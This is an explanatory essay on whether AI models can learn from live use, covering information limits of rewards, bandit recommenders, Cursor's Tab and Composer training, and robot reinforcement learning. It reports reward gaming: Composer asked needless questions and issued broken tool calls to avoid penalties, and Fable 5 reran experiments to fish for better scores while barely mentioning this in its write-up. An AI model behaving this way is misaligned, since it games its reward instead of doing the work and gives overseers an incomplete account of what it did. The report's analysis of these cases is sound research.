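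Horizons have grown quickly, which counts against Patel's suspicion that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones. He based it on a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model may do worse if its developers train it on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. Patel allowed that he might be reading too much into the remark. The growth in horizons doesn't show how much of the ability carried over from short tasks, however, because developers may simply have trained on longer ones.

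Models do less well where success is harder to score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

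*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons predicted from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because the predictions convert scores on Epoch's index into METR time horizons, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But those problems would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

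AI research falls somewhere between the bug and the shop, since a computer can score the result but each experiment is slow. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published. That method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO, and each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, with no internet access.

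On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, but its method slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was 15 per cent. This gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing that helped. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing.

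Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and they still didn't fully match it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. This was one test based on one paper, and language models solved famous open problems in mathematics that same autumn. But the result is still hard to reconcile with the hope that practice on checkable tasks already produces a good all-round researcher.

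None of these tests compares simulated practice with learning from live use, because all the models were frozen. A model that fails at an office task may lack a skill that only real work teaches, or it may lack a few facts about the office that a colleague could have written down, or its developers may not yet have built the right environment. A company can close part of such a gap with practice that resembles the job more closely, as Composer 2's improvement on CursorBench illustrates.

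### Practice worlds that agents build themselves

Patel suggests that an agent could get more practice out of a small amount of real experience through what he calls dreaming. It would use what it saw at work to build a simulation of that workplace, practice there and train the results into its weights. His precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing program that he says would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. For every step in the real game, the program plays dozens of simulated games in a model it has learned. Whether it learns faster than a person depends on whether those simulated games are counted as experience.

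In Patel's version for language models, a user would press a button at the end of a session. Today's coding tools can write a summary at that point using very little computing power. The dreaming system would instead use a huge amount of it to build practice tasks for that user's work. Patel calls the idea speculative, because the world is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, which has a few buttons and a score on the screen. Errors in the simulation could also do harm. If the simulated customers of the bicycle shop never returned anything, the agent might learn to sell them parts that don't fit.

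Several groups are working on world models that could serve as such simulations. *Reinforcement World Model Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach language-model agents to predict the results of their actions. Earlier methods trained a model to reproduce the next observation word for word, so a correct prediction in different words counted as an error. They also relied on recordings from experts or stronger models. In robotics, researchers at Stanford and Tsinghua built Ctrl-World, in which a robot can simulate a task and generate extra training data for itself (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 433*).

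A world model is least reliable in situations that its training data didn't cover, so some developers use an agent to find them. Odyssey's *Introducing PROWL-1* describes an agent that searches for situations where a world model of the game Minecraft makes wrong predictions, and a trainer that uses those failures to improve the model. According to Odyssey, the improved model is more reliable than an ordinarily trained one in scenes outside its training data. For example, waterfalls keep flowing, and blocks stay where the agent put them.

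Induction Labs, a company where David Li works on self-generated training data, tried something similar in November 2026 with a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. The company let a model choose what to explore and then trained a world model on what it found, using no human-supervised data at that stage. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that the method produced up to five times more diverse states and that the world model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark it hadn't trained on. The experiment suggests that people need not choose every practice task, but a specialised model that beats a general one at predicting a terminal's behaviour isn't necessarily better at a programmer's job.

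It also took place where agents can explore and easily undo the effects. An agent can type a strange command into a terminal, see what happens and reset the machine. But it has to double the price of a bicycle chain in a real shop to learn how the shop's customers react.

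## How much a model could learn from its users' traffic

Live use can show how real customers respond to a price change or a bad suggestion. This helps a developer only if there is enough traffic and each exchange contains something worth learning.

There is enough traffic to learn from. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reports in *I/O 2026* that the company's models were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month in May 2026. The figure had been about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. The part of this traffic that comes from outside developers, who build the models into their own software, grew from roughly 19 billion tokens a minute in May to nearly 32 billion in October, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

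Pretraining datasets are small by comparison. Leading models train on "tens of trillions of tokens", according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. At the May rate, Google's models processed 15 trillion tokens in about three and a half hours.

### Why most of the traffic is repetition

Most of those tokens repeat earlier material. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from dozens of companies. By November, accounts that behaved like automated agents were sending 79 per cent of the tokens but only 21 per cent of the requests. An agent typically sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so the model processes the same material dozens or hundreds of times. In October, input made up 99 per cent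 of agents' tokens.

The average agent conversation on OpenRouter had 112 turns. If each turn adds 1,000 new tokens and the agent resends the whole conversation so far each time, the model processes about 6.3 million tokens, of which 112,000 are new. The traffic figure is then about 56 times the amount of new text.

The model wrote part of the new text itself, and it can't learn anything from that part alone. If every rollout earned the same reward, the policy gradient updates would cancel out on average, because a model can't make all of its answers more probable at once. Training needs outside information, such as a user's reply, a failed test or a sales figure, to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Companies can use only some of this material, because many users don't consent to training on their data.

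### At most one bit per verdict

The simplest outside signal is a yes or no, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggestion or whether a test passes. Information theory limits how much a model can learn from each such answer.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In general, an outcome with probability $q$ carries $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a surprising outcome carries more than an expected one. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, a success carries $-\log_2 p$ bits and a failure $-\log_2(1-p)$. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average:

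$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise fails gives an average of 1 bit of information at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.08 bits at $p = 0.01$. At a success rate of 1 per cent, each success gives 6.6 bits, but 99 in 100 attempts fail, as expected, and give about 0.014 bits each.

The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time also yields only 0.08 bits per attempt. In a simulated environment, developers can pick tasks that the model gets right about half the time. In deployment, users choose the tasks and pay for a product that usually works, so the model learns less from each verdict on its work as the product improves.

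Cursor's code-completion model, which learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, so if each of 400 million requests produces one verdict, they carry at most 400 million bits a day, or 50 megabytes. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.12 trillion bits. The verdicts would take at least 2,800 days, or nearly eight years, to supply that many bits.

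That comparison is a useful corrective to the quadrillions, but it is a poor estimate of how long deployment learning would take. A network can't use all of its storage for knowledge. Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and at that rate filling the network would take 350 days instead of 2,800. More importantly, a released model already knows most of what it needs, so it doesn't have to learn everything from scratch.

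DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples, learned from about 5.3 million attempts, which Thinking Machines counts as one bit each. Cursor's traffic could produce that many verdicts in 19 minutes. Those verdicts wouldn't teach a model to do mathematics, but if a few million verdicts can noticeably change how a model reasons, a popular product isn't limited by the number it can collect.

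The 400 million is also an upper limit on what a model could learn from users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions, because programmers accept some suggestions out of haste, and thousands of them probably reject nearly the same bad suggestion on the same day. The figure leaves out everything users write, which may matter more than those decisions.

### Information per token

The philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Each token can provide up to about 16 bits of information, since the model has to predict it from some 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of training, because a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next.

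With a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing until it finishes a whole attempt, and then it gets at most one bit of information. DeepSeek-R1 wrote roughly 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, so it would get less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person about an hour and a half uses a million tokens. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

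By this reasoning, long jobs give a model the least information for the time they take, though they are what live use is supposed to be good for. If an agent manages a project for a month and its client then says whether it went well, training on that verdict alone gives the model at most one bit of information for the whole month.

Ord's ratio measures information against computing power, however, and in live use the customer has already paid for the attempt. Generating long attempts to get a single bit is the most wasteful part of practice, but it costs the developer nothing extra if the attempts were useful work anyway. The developer still has to pay for training on them. By Thinking Machines' count, working backwards through the network to find the update takes about twice as much arithmetic as running it forwards. Live use therefore looks cheaper than Ord's figures suggest, though the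 number of bits is still small.

Ord qualifies the argument too. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. A graded score can carry more information than a pass or a fail. Most importantly, the bits aren't equally valuable, since success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely matters.

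Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning produced such large gains by teaching a narrow skill deeply, while doing little for anything else. DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining was much broader, covering even fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics, which no developer had set out to teach.

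If Ord is right, this counts in favour of learning from deployment, because users bring variety that a set of practice environments lacks. But covering all of that variety would take a great many verdicts, and Ord's explanation is a hypothesis that has not been tested directly.

Ord's separate claim that reinforcement learning improves slowly with more computing power has weaker support. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises the claim as saying that developers need roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of letting a model do 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI replies that the data on this are thin. Low information per token also wouldn't fully explain such a pattern, because a constant shortage would multiply the training needed for every level of ability by the same factor, without making each improvement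 harder than the last. The information would have to become scarcer as training goes on, which could happen if the attempts keep getting longer.

### Thinking Machines' argument and its test

Thinking Machines, an AI company, reaches a similar limit from the mathematics of the update. For a single attempt, the policy gradient is $G = S \cdot \text{Adv}$. Here $S$ is the change in the weights that would make the attempt more probable, and $\text{Adv}$, the advantage, is how far its reward was above or below average. Let $R$ be the unknown rule that decides which attempts deserve a reward, and let $I(X;R)$ be the information that $X$ gives about that rule. Then, given everything that happened earlier in training,

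$$I(G;R) \le I(S,\text{Adv};R) = I(\text{Adv};R \mid S) \le H(\text{Adv}).$$

The first step holds because multiplying two quantities can't add information. The second holds because $S$ depends only on the attempt, which the model produced without access to the rule. All the information about the rule must therefore come from the advantage, which is a single number. If the advantage can take $B$ distinct values, it carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits, regardless of the attempt's length or the model's size. If the model never earns a reward, the advantage is always zero and the model learns nothing from training.

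Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this. If training on rewards supplies so little information, it should need very little room in the network. The company used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For each table of weights $W$ in the network, LoRA substitutes

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and $B$ and $A$ are much smaller tables. At the smallest setting, called rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. This gave a Llama model with 8 billion weights only about 3 million new numbers to train.

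The model practised on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the verdicts carried at most 320,000 bits. Training the rank 1 add-on worked as well as training all 8 billion weights. A larger experiment, with a different model and harder problems, gave nearly identical learning curves for add-ons of different sizes. When the company trained add-ons on written examples instead, the small ones fell behind at a point that depended on their size, as one would expect if text supplies far more information than verdicts do.

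The test is less precise than the theory. An add-on with 3 million numbers can store much more than 320,000 bits, so the result would look the same if the model had learned ten times as much as the theory allows. The test shows that a small add-on can hold what a model learns from reward training, at least for mathematics and models of this size.

Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm, has tried to make the space much smaller with a method that compresses the final result into a few kilobytes. It notes that training directly in such a small space often works poorly because rewards are sparse. Even a change that takes little storage can therefore be hard to find, so Bridgewater first trains an unrestricted teacher and then has a small student copy it, with feedback on every token.

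Thinking Machines says its limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. An agent that also learns to predict what it will observe, as Sutton and others who favour world models would want, could learn more from each attempt.

The proof also fits live use less well than it fits a mathematics exercise, because it assumes that the attempt itself contains no information about what deserves a reward. In a conversation, the record includes the user's replies and the model's later responses to them. If a user writes "no, keep the old file format" on turn three, the rest of the session contains information about what that user wanted, so the one-bit limit no longer strictly holds. An ordinary policy gradient would still make poor use of this information, because it weights the whole session by one number.

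### Corrections, error messages and irrelevant detail

A correction carries more information than a rejection because it shows what would have been right. Suppose a completion model considers 1,000 continuations equally likely and shows the programmer one of them. Learning whether that guess was right gives the model's developer about 0.011 bits on average. If the programmer deletes it and types the continuation they wanted, the developer learns which of the 1,000 it was, which provides about 10 bits, or almost 900 times as much. With only two possible continuations, the difference disappears because rejecting one reveals the other.

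Error messages and observed results are informative in the same way. A failed build shows only that something is wrong, but an error message that names one line in a file of about a thousand adds about 10 bits, plus the information in its description of the fault. Thinking Machines estimates that ordinary text carries around 1 bit per token for a trained language model, and Ord estimates about 3, so a 30-token correction might carry 30 to 90 bits. A company that trains only on thumbs up and thumbs down therefore discards most of the information its users provide.

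But the number of bits is a bad guide to what is worth learning. Suppose an agent updates a shop's website and produces a log with 10,000 random session numbers of 128 bits each. Those numbers contain 1.28 million bits that no model could have predicted, more than all the verdicts in Thinking Machines' mathematics experiment, but none of them is useful. A message from the shop's owner that customers in Germany can't pay might contain only 20 bits, but from it the developer can learn that the update broke the checkout and roughly where to look.

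Patel had earlier argued that reinforcement learning gets much less information from each sample than ordinary training on text does, but in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he suggests that this may be an advantage. A model that learned to reproduce every token of a working session would be memorising a transcript, which is not how people get better at their jobs. A reward changes the model only where the change affects the outcome, so it disturbs less of what the model already knows. Patel sees the problem as how to pick out the few useful lessons from a session and train only those into the weights. One proposal is self-distillation, which gives feedback on every token instead of one number at the end.

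Patel's revised view is more convincing than a simple count of bits, but it makes the premise harder to test because nobody has a measure of relevant bits. A developer can count the tokens and calculate the maximum number of bits the verdicts can carry, but usually can't tell whether a week of customer complaints contains anything worth learning until somebody trains a model on it.

### What a session leaves in memory

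Patel also compares how much a model stores per token in its context and in its weights. As a language model reads text, it saves a set of numbers for each token in a store called the KV cache, so that it can refer back to them later. In the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, this cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token. The weights take up 1.12 trillion bits and were trained on 15 trillion tokens, so they have room for about 0.075 bits per training token. The cache therefore holds about 35 million times as much per token as the weights do.

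Patel uses this to explain why models learn quickly from their context and slowly through training. A model can apply a single remark in its context because the remark is there in full detail. Training has to fit each remark into a tiny amount of space, along with everything else the model knows. Keeping the full detail in context takes a lot of memory. The cache for a session of around 430,000 tokens needs as much as the entire set of weights.

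The factor of 35 million compares storage, though, and greatly exaggerates the difference in knowledge. A token is one choice out of roughly 100,000, so 17 bits are enough to identify it. The other 2.6 million or so bits cached for it are intermediate results that the model could recompute from the text.

One user's session provides very little training data by the standards of current methods. Patel observes that the products that learn from live use have learned the same thing from all their users at once. Cursor's 400 million daily requests all train one skill, predicting which edits a programmer will accept, so that volume is weak evidence of whether a model could learn one company's habits.

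If a company has 50 programmers and each sees 200 suggestions a day, they produce 10,000 verdicts a day. At that pace, they would need 32 working days to match the 320,000 verdicts in Thinking Machines' mathematics experiment, which may be feasible for a company that wants suggestions in its own style. But an agent that completes three large projects a year there would receive only three verdicts, or three bits of information, in that year.

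### The millionth consultant

Even the shared lessons may become scarcer as more copies of a model are deployed. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, imagines a company that deploys AI consultants. The first thousand each learn a lot on the job, and the next thousand learn less. Patel doubts that the millionth will often see something important that the other 999,999 missed, and suspects that the benefit follows a power law in the number of copies. Under such a power law, each further gain requires multiplying the number of copies, so adding a fixed number helps less and less.

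One can object that many jobs consist largely of rare cases. A tax adviser may see a particular combination of residence, inheritance and divorce once in a career, but a client who hires an adviser to do the whole job expects them to handle it. If a case comes up once in a million jobs, a thousand copies of a model doing one job each will almost certainly miss it, while a million copies have a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. In research, which aims to find what nobody has seen before, even the billionth copy might find something new.

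A simple model shows that this objection and Patel's suspicion can both be right. Suppose the $k$-th most common situation in a job has a probability of roughly $1/k^2$, so the most common is four times as frequent as the second and nine times as frequent as the third. After $n$ jobs, the agents have probably met the $\sqrt{n}$ most common situations, those with a probability above $1/n$. A thousand jobs then cover about 32 kinds of situation, and a million cover about 1,000. The later copies find most of the new kinds, but by the millionth job it takes about 2,000 more jobs to find another one.

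Whether it is worth searching for rare situations depends on how much harm mishandling them would do. In self-driving or medicine, a single one can justify a long search, but in routine office work it may be cheaper to pass the odd case to a person. The mathematical model also implies that a company with ten times as many users as its rival would meet only about three times as many kinds of situation. Patel doesn't expect the first company that makes progress on continual learning to dominate the market, partly because of these diminishing returns.

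Lessons that apply to only one workplace don't run out in the same way. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook task for deep learning. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody will build a training programme for each such small task. AI assistants in a thousand laboratories would each have something new to learn, but what one learned about its laboratory's stain might be of little use to the others.

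Rare cases and local habits are the strongest reasons to learn from live use, since simulations are likely to leave them out. But yes-or-no verdicts help least with these, because a case that occurs once yields at most one bit. To learn much from it, a model would need the biologist to explain why the dot wasn't a macrophage, and a training method that could use an explanation given only once.

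## Systems that already learn from live use

Several products and robots already learn from feedback during live use, mostly in situations that recur all day, where even a yes or a no is useful. The oldest examples are recommender systems, which pick the article or film a visitor sees.

### Recommender systems

Around 2010, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page highlighted one of four news articles at a time. Human editors refreshed the pool of articles every hour, so software trained only on last month's clicks would have had no data on most of them.

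Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler can learn how much each machine pays only by playing it. The context is the information the system has before it chooses, such as the visitor's age. Each choice earns its reward at once and doesn't affect the next visitor, which makes the problem much simpler than running a shop.

One popular solution is an algorithm named LinUCB. As *Personalized Web Search* (2015) explains, it always picks the article with the highest optimistic estimate:

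$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left( x_{t,a}^\top \theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x_{t,a}^\top A_a^{-1} x_{t,a}} \right).$$

Here $x_{t,a}$ describes the visitor and the article, and $\theta_a$ holds the weights the algorithm has learned for that article. The first term is the predicted chance of a click. The second term is a bonus that is large when the algorithm has little evidence, based on the table $A_a$, which records what kinds of visitors have already seen the article. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the bonus counts.

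If LinUCB ignores all differences between visitors, the bonus after $n$ showings is $\alpha/\sqrt{1+n}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an article with an estimated click rate of 5 per cent after 9,999 showings scores 0.055. A newer article with an estimate of only 2 per cent after 99 showings scores 0.07, so LinUCB shows the newer one. If visitors keep ignoring it, its bonus shrinks and LinUCB goes back to showing the older one.

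*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) describes a test of LinUCB on logged rather than live visits to the Yahoo panel. Logs are hard to learn from because they only record how readers responded to the article the old system showed them. If that system showed a football story almost entirely to young men, the story's click rate is a poor guide to whether other readers would click on it.

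The usual correction is to record the probability $p_i$ with which the old system made each choice, and divide by it:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_i) = a_i]}{p_i}\, r_i.$$

This estimates the average reward $\hat{V}$ that a new rule $\pi$ would have earned. It counts only the visits on which the new rule would have made the same choice as the old system. A click on an article that had a 10 per cent chance of appearing counts ten times, because it stands in for similar visitors who saw something else. If the old system would never have shown the article to such a visitor, no reweighting can estimate how that visitor would have responded. To keep learning, a system therefore has to show people some things that it doesn't predict they will like.

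The method also depends on visits being roughly independent. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) calls this assumption reasonable for a news page, but it would be much less reasonable for successive decisions in a single project.

### Cursor Tab

Much like Yahoo's system, Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, chooses what to show, but it can also show nothing. It runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, so bad suggestions quickly become a nuisance.

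ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* describes a separate filter that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, used around 2022 to reduce unwanted suggestions. The filter used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, to estimate the chance that a suggestion would be accepted. It hid any suggestion with a chance below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to choose when not to make a suggestion.

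In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent, though it never has to output that chance as a number. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model could suggest further edits elsewhere in the code. The system is in effect a contextual bandit with a large neural network in place of LinUCB's linear formula.

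According to ZenML, the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase and programmers used to accept 30 per cent of suggestions, which is ZenML's guess, the new model would make 79 suggestions for every 100 the old one made, and programmers would accept 38.4 per cent of them. The number accepted would stay at about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

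So Tab seems to have learned mainly when not to interrupt. This helps programmers, but it is a narrower skill than writing better code. The suggestions may also have improved a little, because a filter that only removed suggestions would have had to be perfect to keep all 30 good ones. Tab gets no feedback on the suggestions it withholds, just as Yahoo got none on the articles it didn't show.

Outside researchers have tried Cursor's method on a much smaller scale. In *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), the developers of the open training system RLinf modified a free coding tool to report whether its user accepted each suggestion within ten seconds. They didn't have enough users, so they had another language model score the suggestions from 0 to 10. After training on about 3,000 examples, a model with 1.5 billion weights raised its score from 4.5 to 6.9 on a separate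 set of 1,000 examples, beating the 6.5 scored by a 32-billion-weight model from the same family. The experiment shows that the training method works when feedback is plentiful and consistent, but not how well it works with real programmers, whose feedback is sparse and inconsistent.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a harder job than Tab because it edits whole projects and runs commands. Cursor trains it mostly in simulation, but in March 2026 the company described a further stage of training on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they train on live use mainly because the person directing the agent is hard to simulate.

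Cursor starts each round with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. It converts the users' reactions into rewards, uses them to adjust all the model's weights, and checks the new version for any loss of ability with a set of tests that includes CursorBench. If the results are good, it releases the new version. A round takes about five hours.

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving some users the new version and others the old one. The new version's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. These improvements are modest. If 100 in every 1,000 requests used to end in a dissatisfied reply, and the 3.13 per cent is a relative change, about 97 would now. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error.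 They also don't say how many rounds of training separated the two versions, and gains this small would be impressive only if they took few rounds.

These effects are small, which helps explain why the method needs so much traffic. A standard test needs about 140,000 requests in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 100 to 97 dissatisfied replies per 1,000. Training is noisy too. A live request usually gets one attempt and one reaction, with no repeat attempts to compare, so a complaint may mean that the model did badly, the task was very hard, or the user was in a bad mood. Only a large batch averages out these differences, and Cursor needs four times as much data to halve the noise.

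Cursor also wants all this data to come from the version it is about to update. Suppose the current version asks too few questions before it edits. Training on its data will reward asking more, and one update may be enough to fix the problem. If Cursor then trained the new version on the old data, the updates would keep pushing it to ask more questions, even if users now found them tiresome. Fresh data would show that asking more no longer helped. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy training makes this kind of overshooting more likely.

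### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Something like the earlier example about questions happened with Cursor's Composer, although stale data wasn't the cause. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much. Without a correction, the share of responses that contained edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

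Tab's reward has the same structure, with zero for doing nothing. That zero is central to Tab's design because a programmer who gets no suggestion just carries on typing, whereas one who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets a question back still has the bug.

The other problem arose because Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and it began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. The training update could produce this behavior without any planning by the model. It makes failed attempts less probable, which shifts probability to other outputs. Broken calls were never penalized, so they could gain some of that probability. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and treating them as failures.

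Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more opportunities to game its reward but makes this harder to get away with, because real users want their work done. Each attempt, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report". That is plausible for failures that users notice and that affect the reward. But Cursor discovered the excess questions by monitoring the edit rate, so users' reactions alone had not been enough to correct the problem.

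The episode also makes the A/B result harder to interpret. If Composer avoids risky edits, a larger share of the edits it does make will survive, even if it is no better at programming. Cursor says it stabilised the edit rate, so this may not explain the gain, but the published figures can't rule it out.

### Later versions of Composer

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. Like Composer 2, it started from the open model Kimi K2.5 (Chowdhry, *Cursor*, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's improvement to more training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an outside account, also describes reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the product.

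Even at Cursor, which has the best-known live training loop, the main explanation for a major new version was better simulated training before release. The two kinds of training can work together, with simulation providing the large gains and live use correcting its errors. It is less clear how long Cursor will keep training Composer on live use. By November 2026, the models menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed xAI's Grok but not Composer.

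### Why robots need their own experience

Live data is harder to replace in robotics, because a crumpled shirt is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Developers usually train them on recordings of people operating the robot by remote control.

*π\*0.6* (2025), which introduces a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, explains why such recordings aren't enough. A small mistake, such as gripping a cup slightly off-centre, puts the robot in a situation its training data didn't cover, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. Getting a robot to succeed half the time is fairly easy, but these growing errors make it hard to get one to succeed nearly every time. The robot needs to practise recovering from the mistakes it actually makes.

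The company's method, Recap, starts with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then attempts a task, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. The technical paper on the model, *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), describes how Recap identifies which moments of an attempt were good.

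It trains a second network, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1, and failure carries a large extra cost. The advantage of an action is then

$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at each step and $V(o_t)$ is the predicted total of the rewards still to come, given what the robot observes at time $t$. Suppose that an espresso-making robot is 100 steps from finishing, so $V = -100$. Ten steps later it has grasped the coffee holder at a bad angle, and the network now predicts 130 more steps. The advantage is $-10 - 130 + 100 = -40$. The bad grasp therefore gets the blame, even though the failure only becomes obvious later, when the holder won't fit into the machine.

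Recap turns each of these numbers into a label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and trains the robot's model on all the data with the labels attached. In use, the model always gets the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that the value function rated good.

This gets around the on-policy problem. Cursor can discard old data because it will have plenty more in a few hours, but a robot's attempts are slow and expensive. Recap can reuse all of its data, including human demonstrations and attempts by earlier versions of the model. PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, performed far worse than Recap on the same data in a test of folding T-shirts and shorts.

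Robot practice had a much larger effect than Composer's live training. It more than doubled the number of successful espressos and folded items per hour on the harder tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. It also needed little data. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots raised the number of successes per hour by about 50 per cent. Assembling cardboard boxes needed more data, with each round using 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. Output dropped after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

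The robots still depended on people to judge the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. For each round, the developers retrained the original pretrained checkpoint on all the data so far instead of continuing from the previous round's weights, because they found that starting over prevented the model from drifting.

### Learning in minutes, and learning from customers

Physical Intelligence has since tried both a faster and a slower approach. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes the faster one, in which a robot can improve after every attempt if most of its network stays frozen. The large model produces a compact summary of what it perceives, and a small network learns from that summary how to adjust the large model's movements. The small network runs on the robot and can update hundreds of times a second.

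Training the robot to plug in an Ethernet cable took 15 minutes of robot data, or two hours including resetting the scene. The median attempt then took 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the original model and 146 for a person operating the robot. But the robot had learned only the delicate last stage of a task it could already mostly do.

The slower approach uses data from paying customers. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two partner companies. Weave's robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack online orders in warehouses. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to a new model's pretraining, missed grasps fell by 42 per cent and human interventions by 50 per cent. One of Ultra's robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy, with people stepping in for the rest. Those interventions become training data for the next model.

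The robot in the laundromat does real work for real customers, but it improves only with each new release, much as a chatbot does when its company adds old logs to the next model. Other companies promise more immediate learning. Reimagine Robotics wants factory workers to show a robot a task and correct it on the spot, according to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026). The Robot Report mentions that the Chinese company AgiBot has put a system for real-world reinforcement learning into a factory pilot.

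### Fleets of 16 and 96 robots

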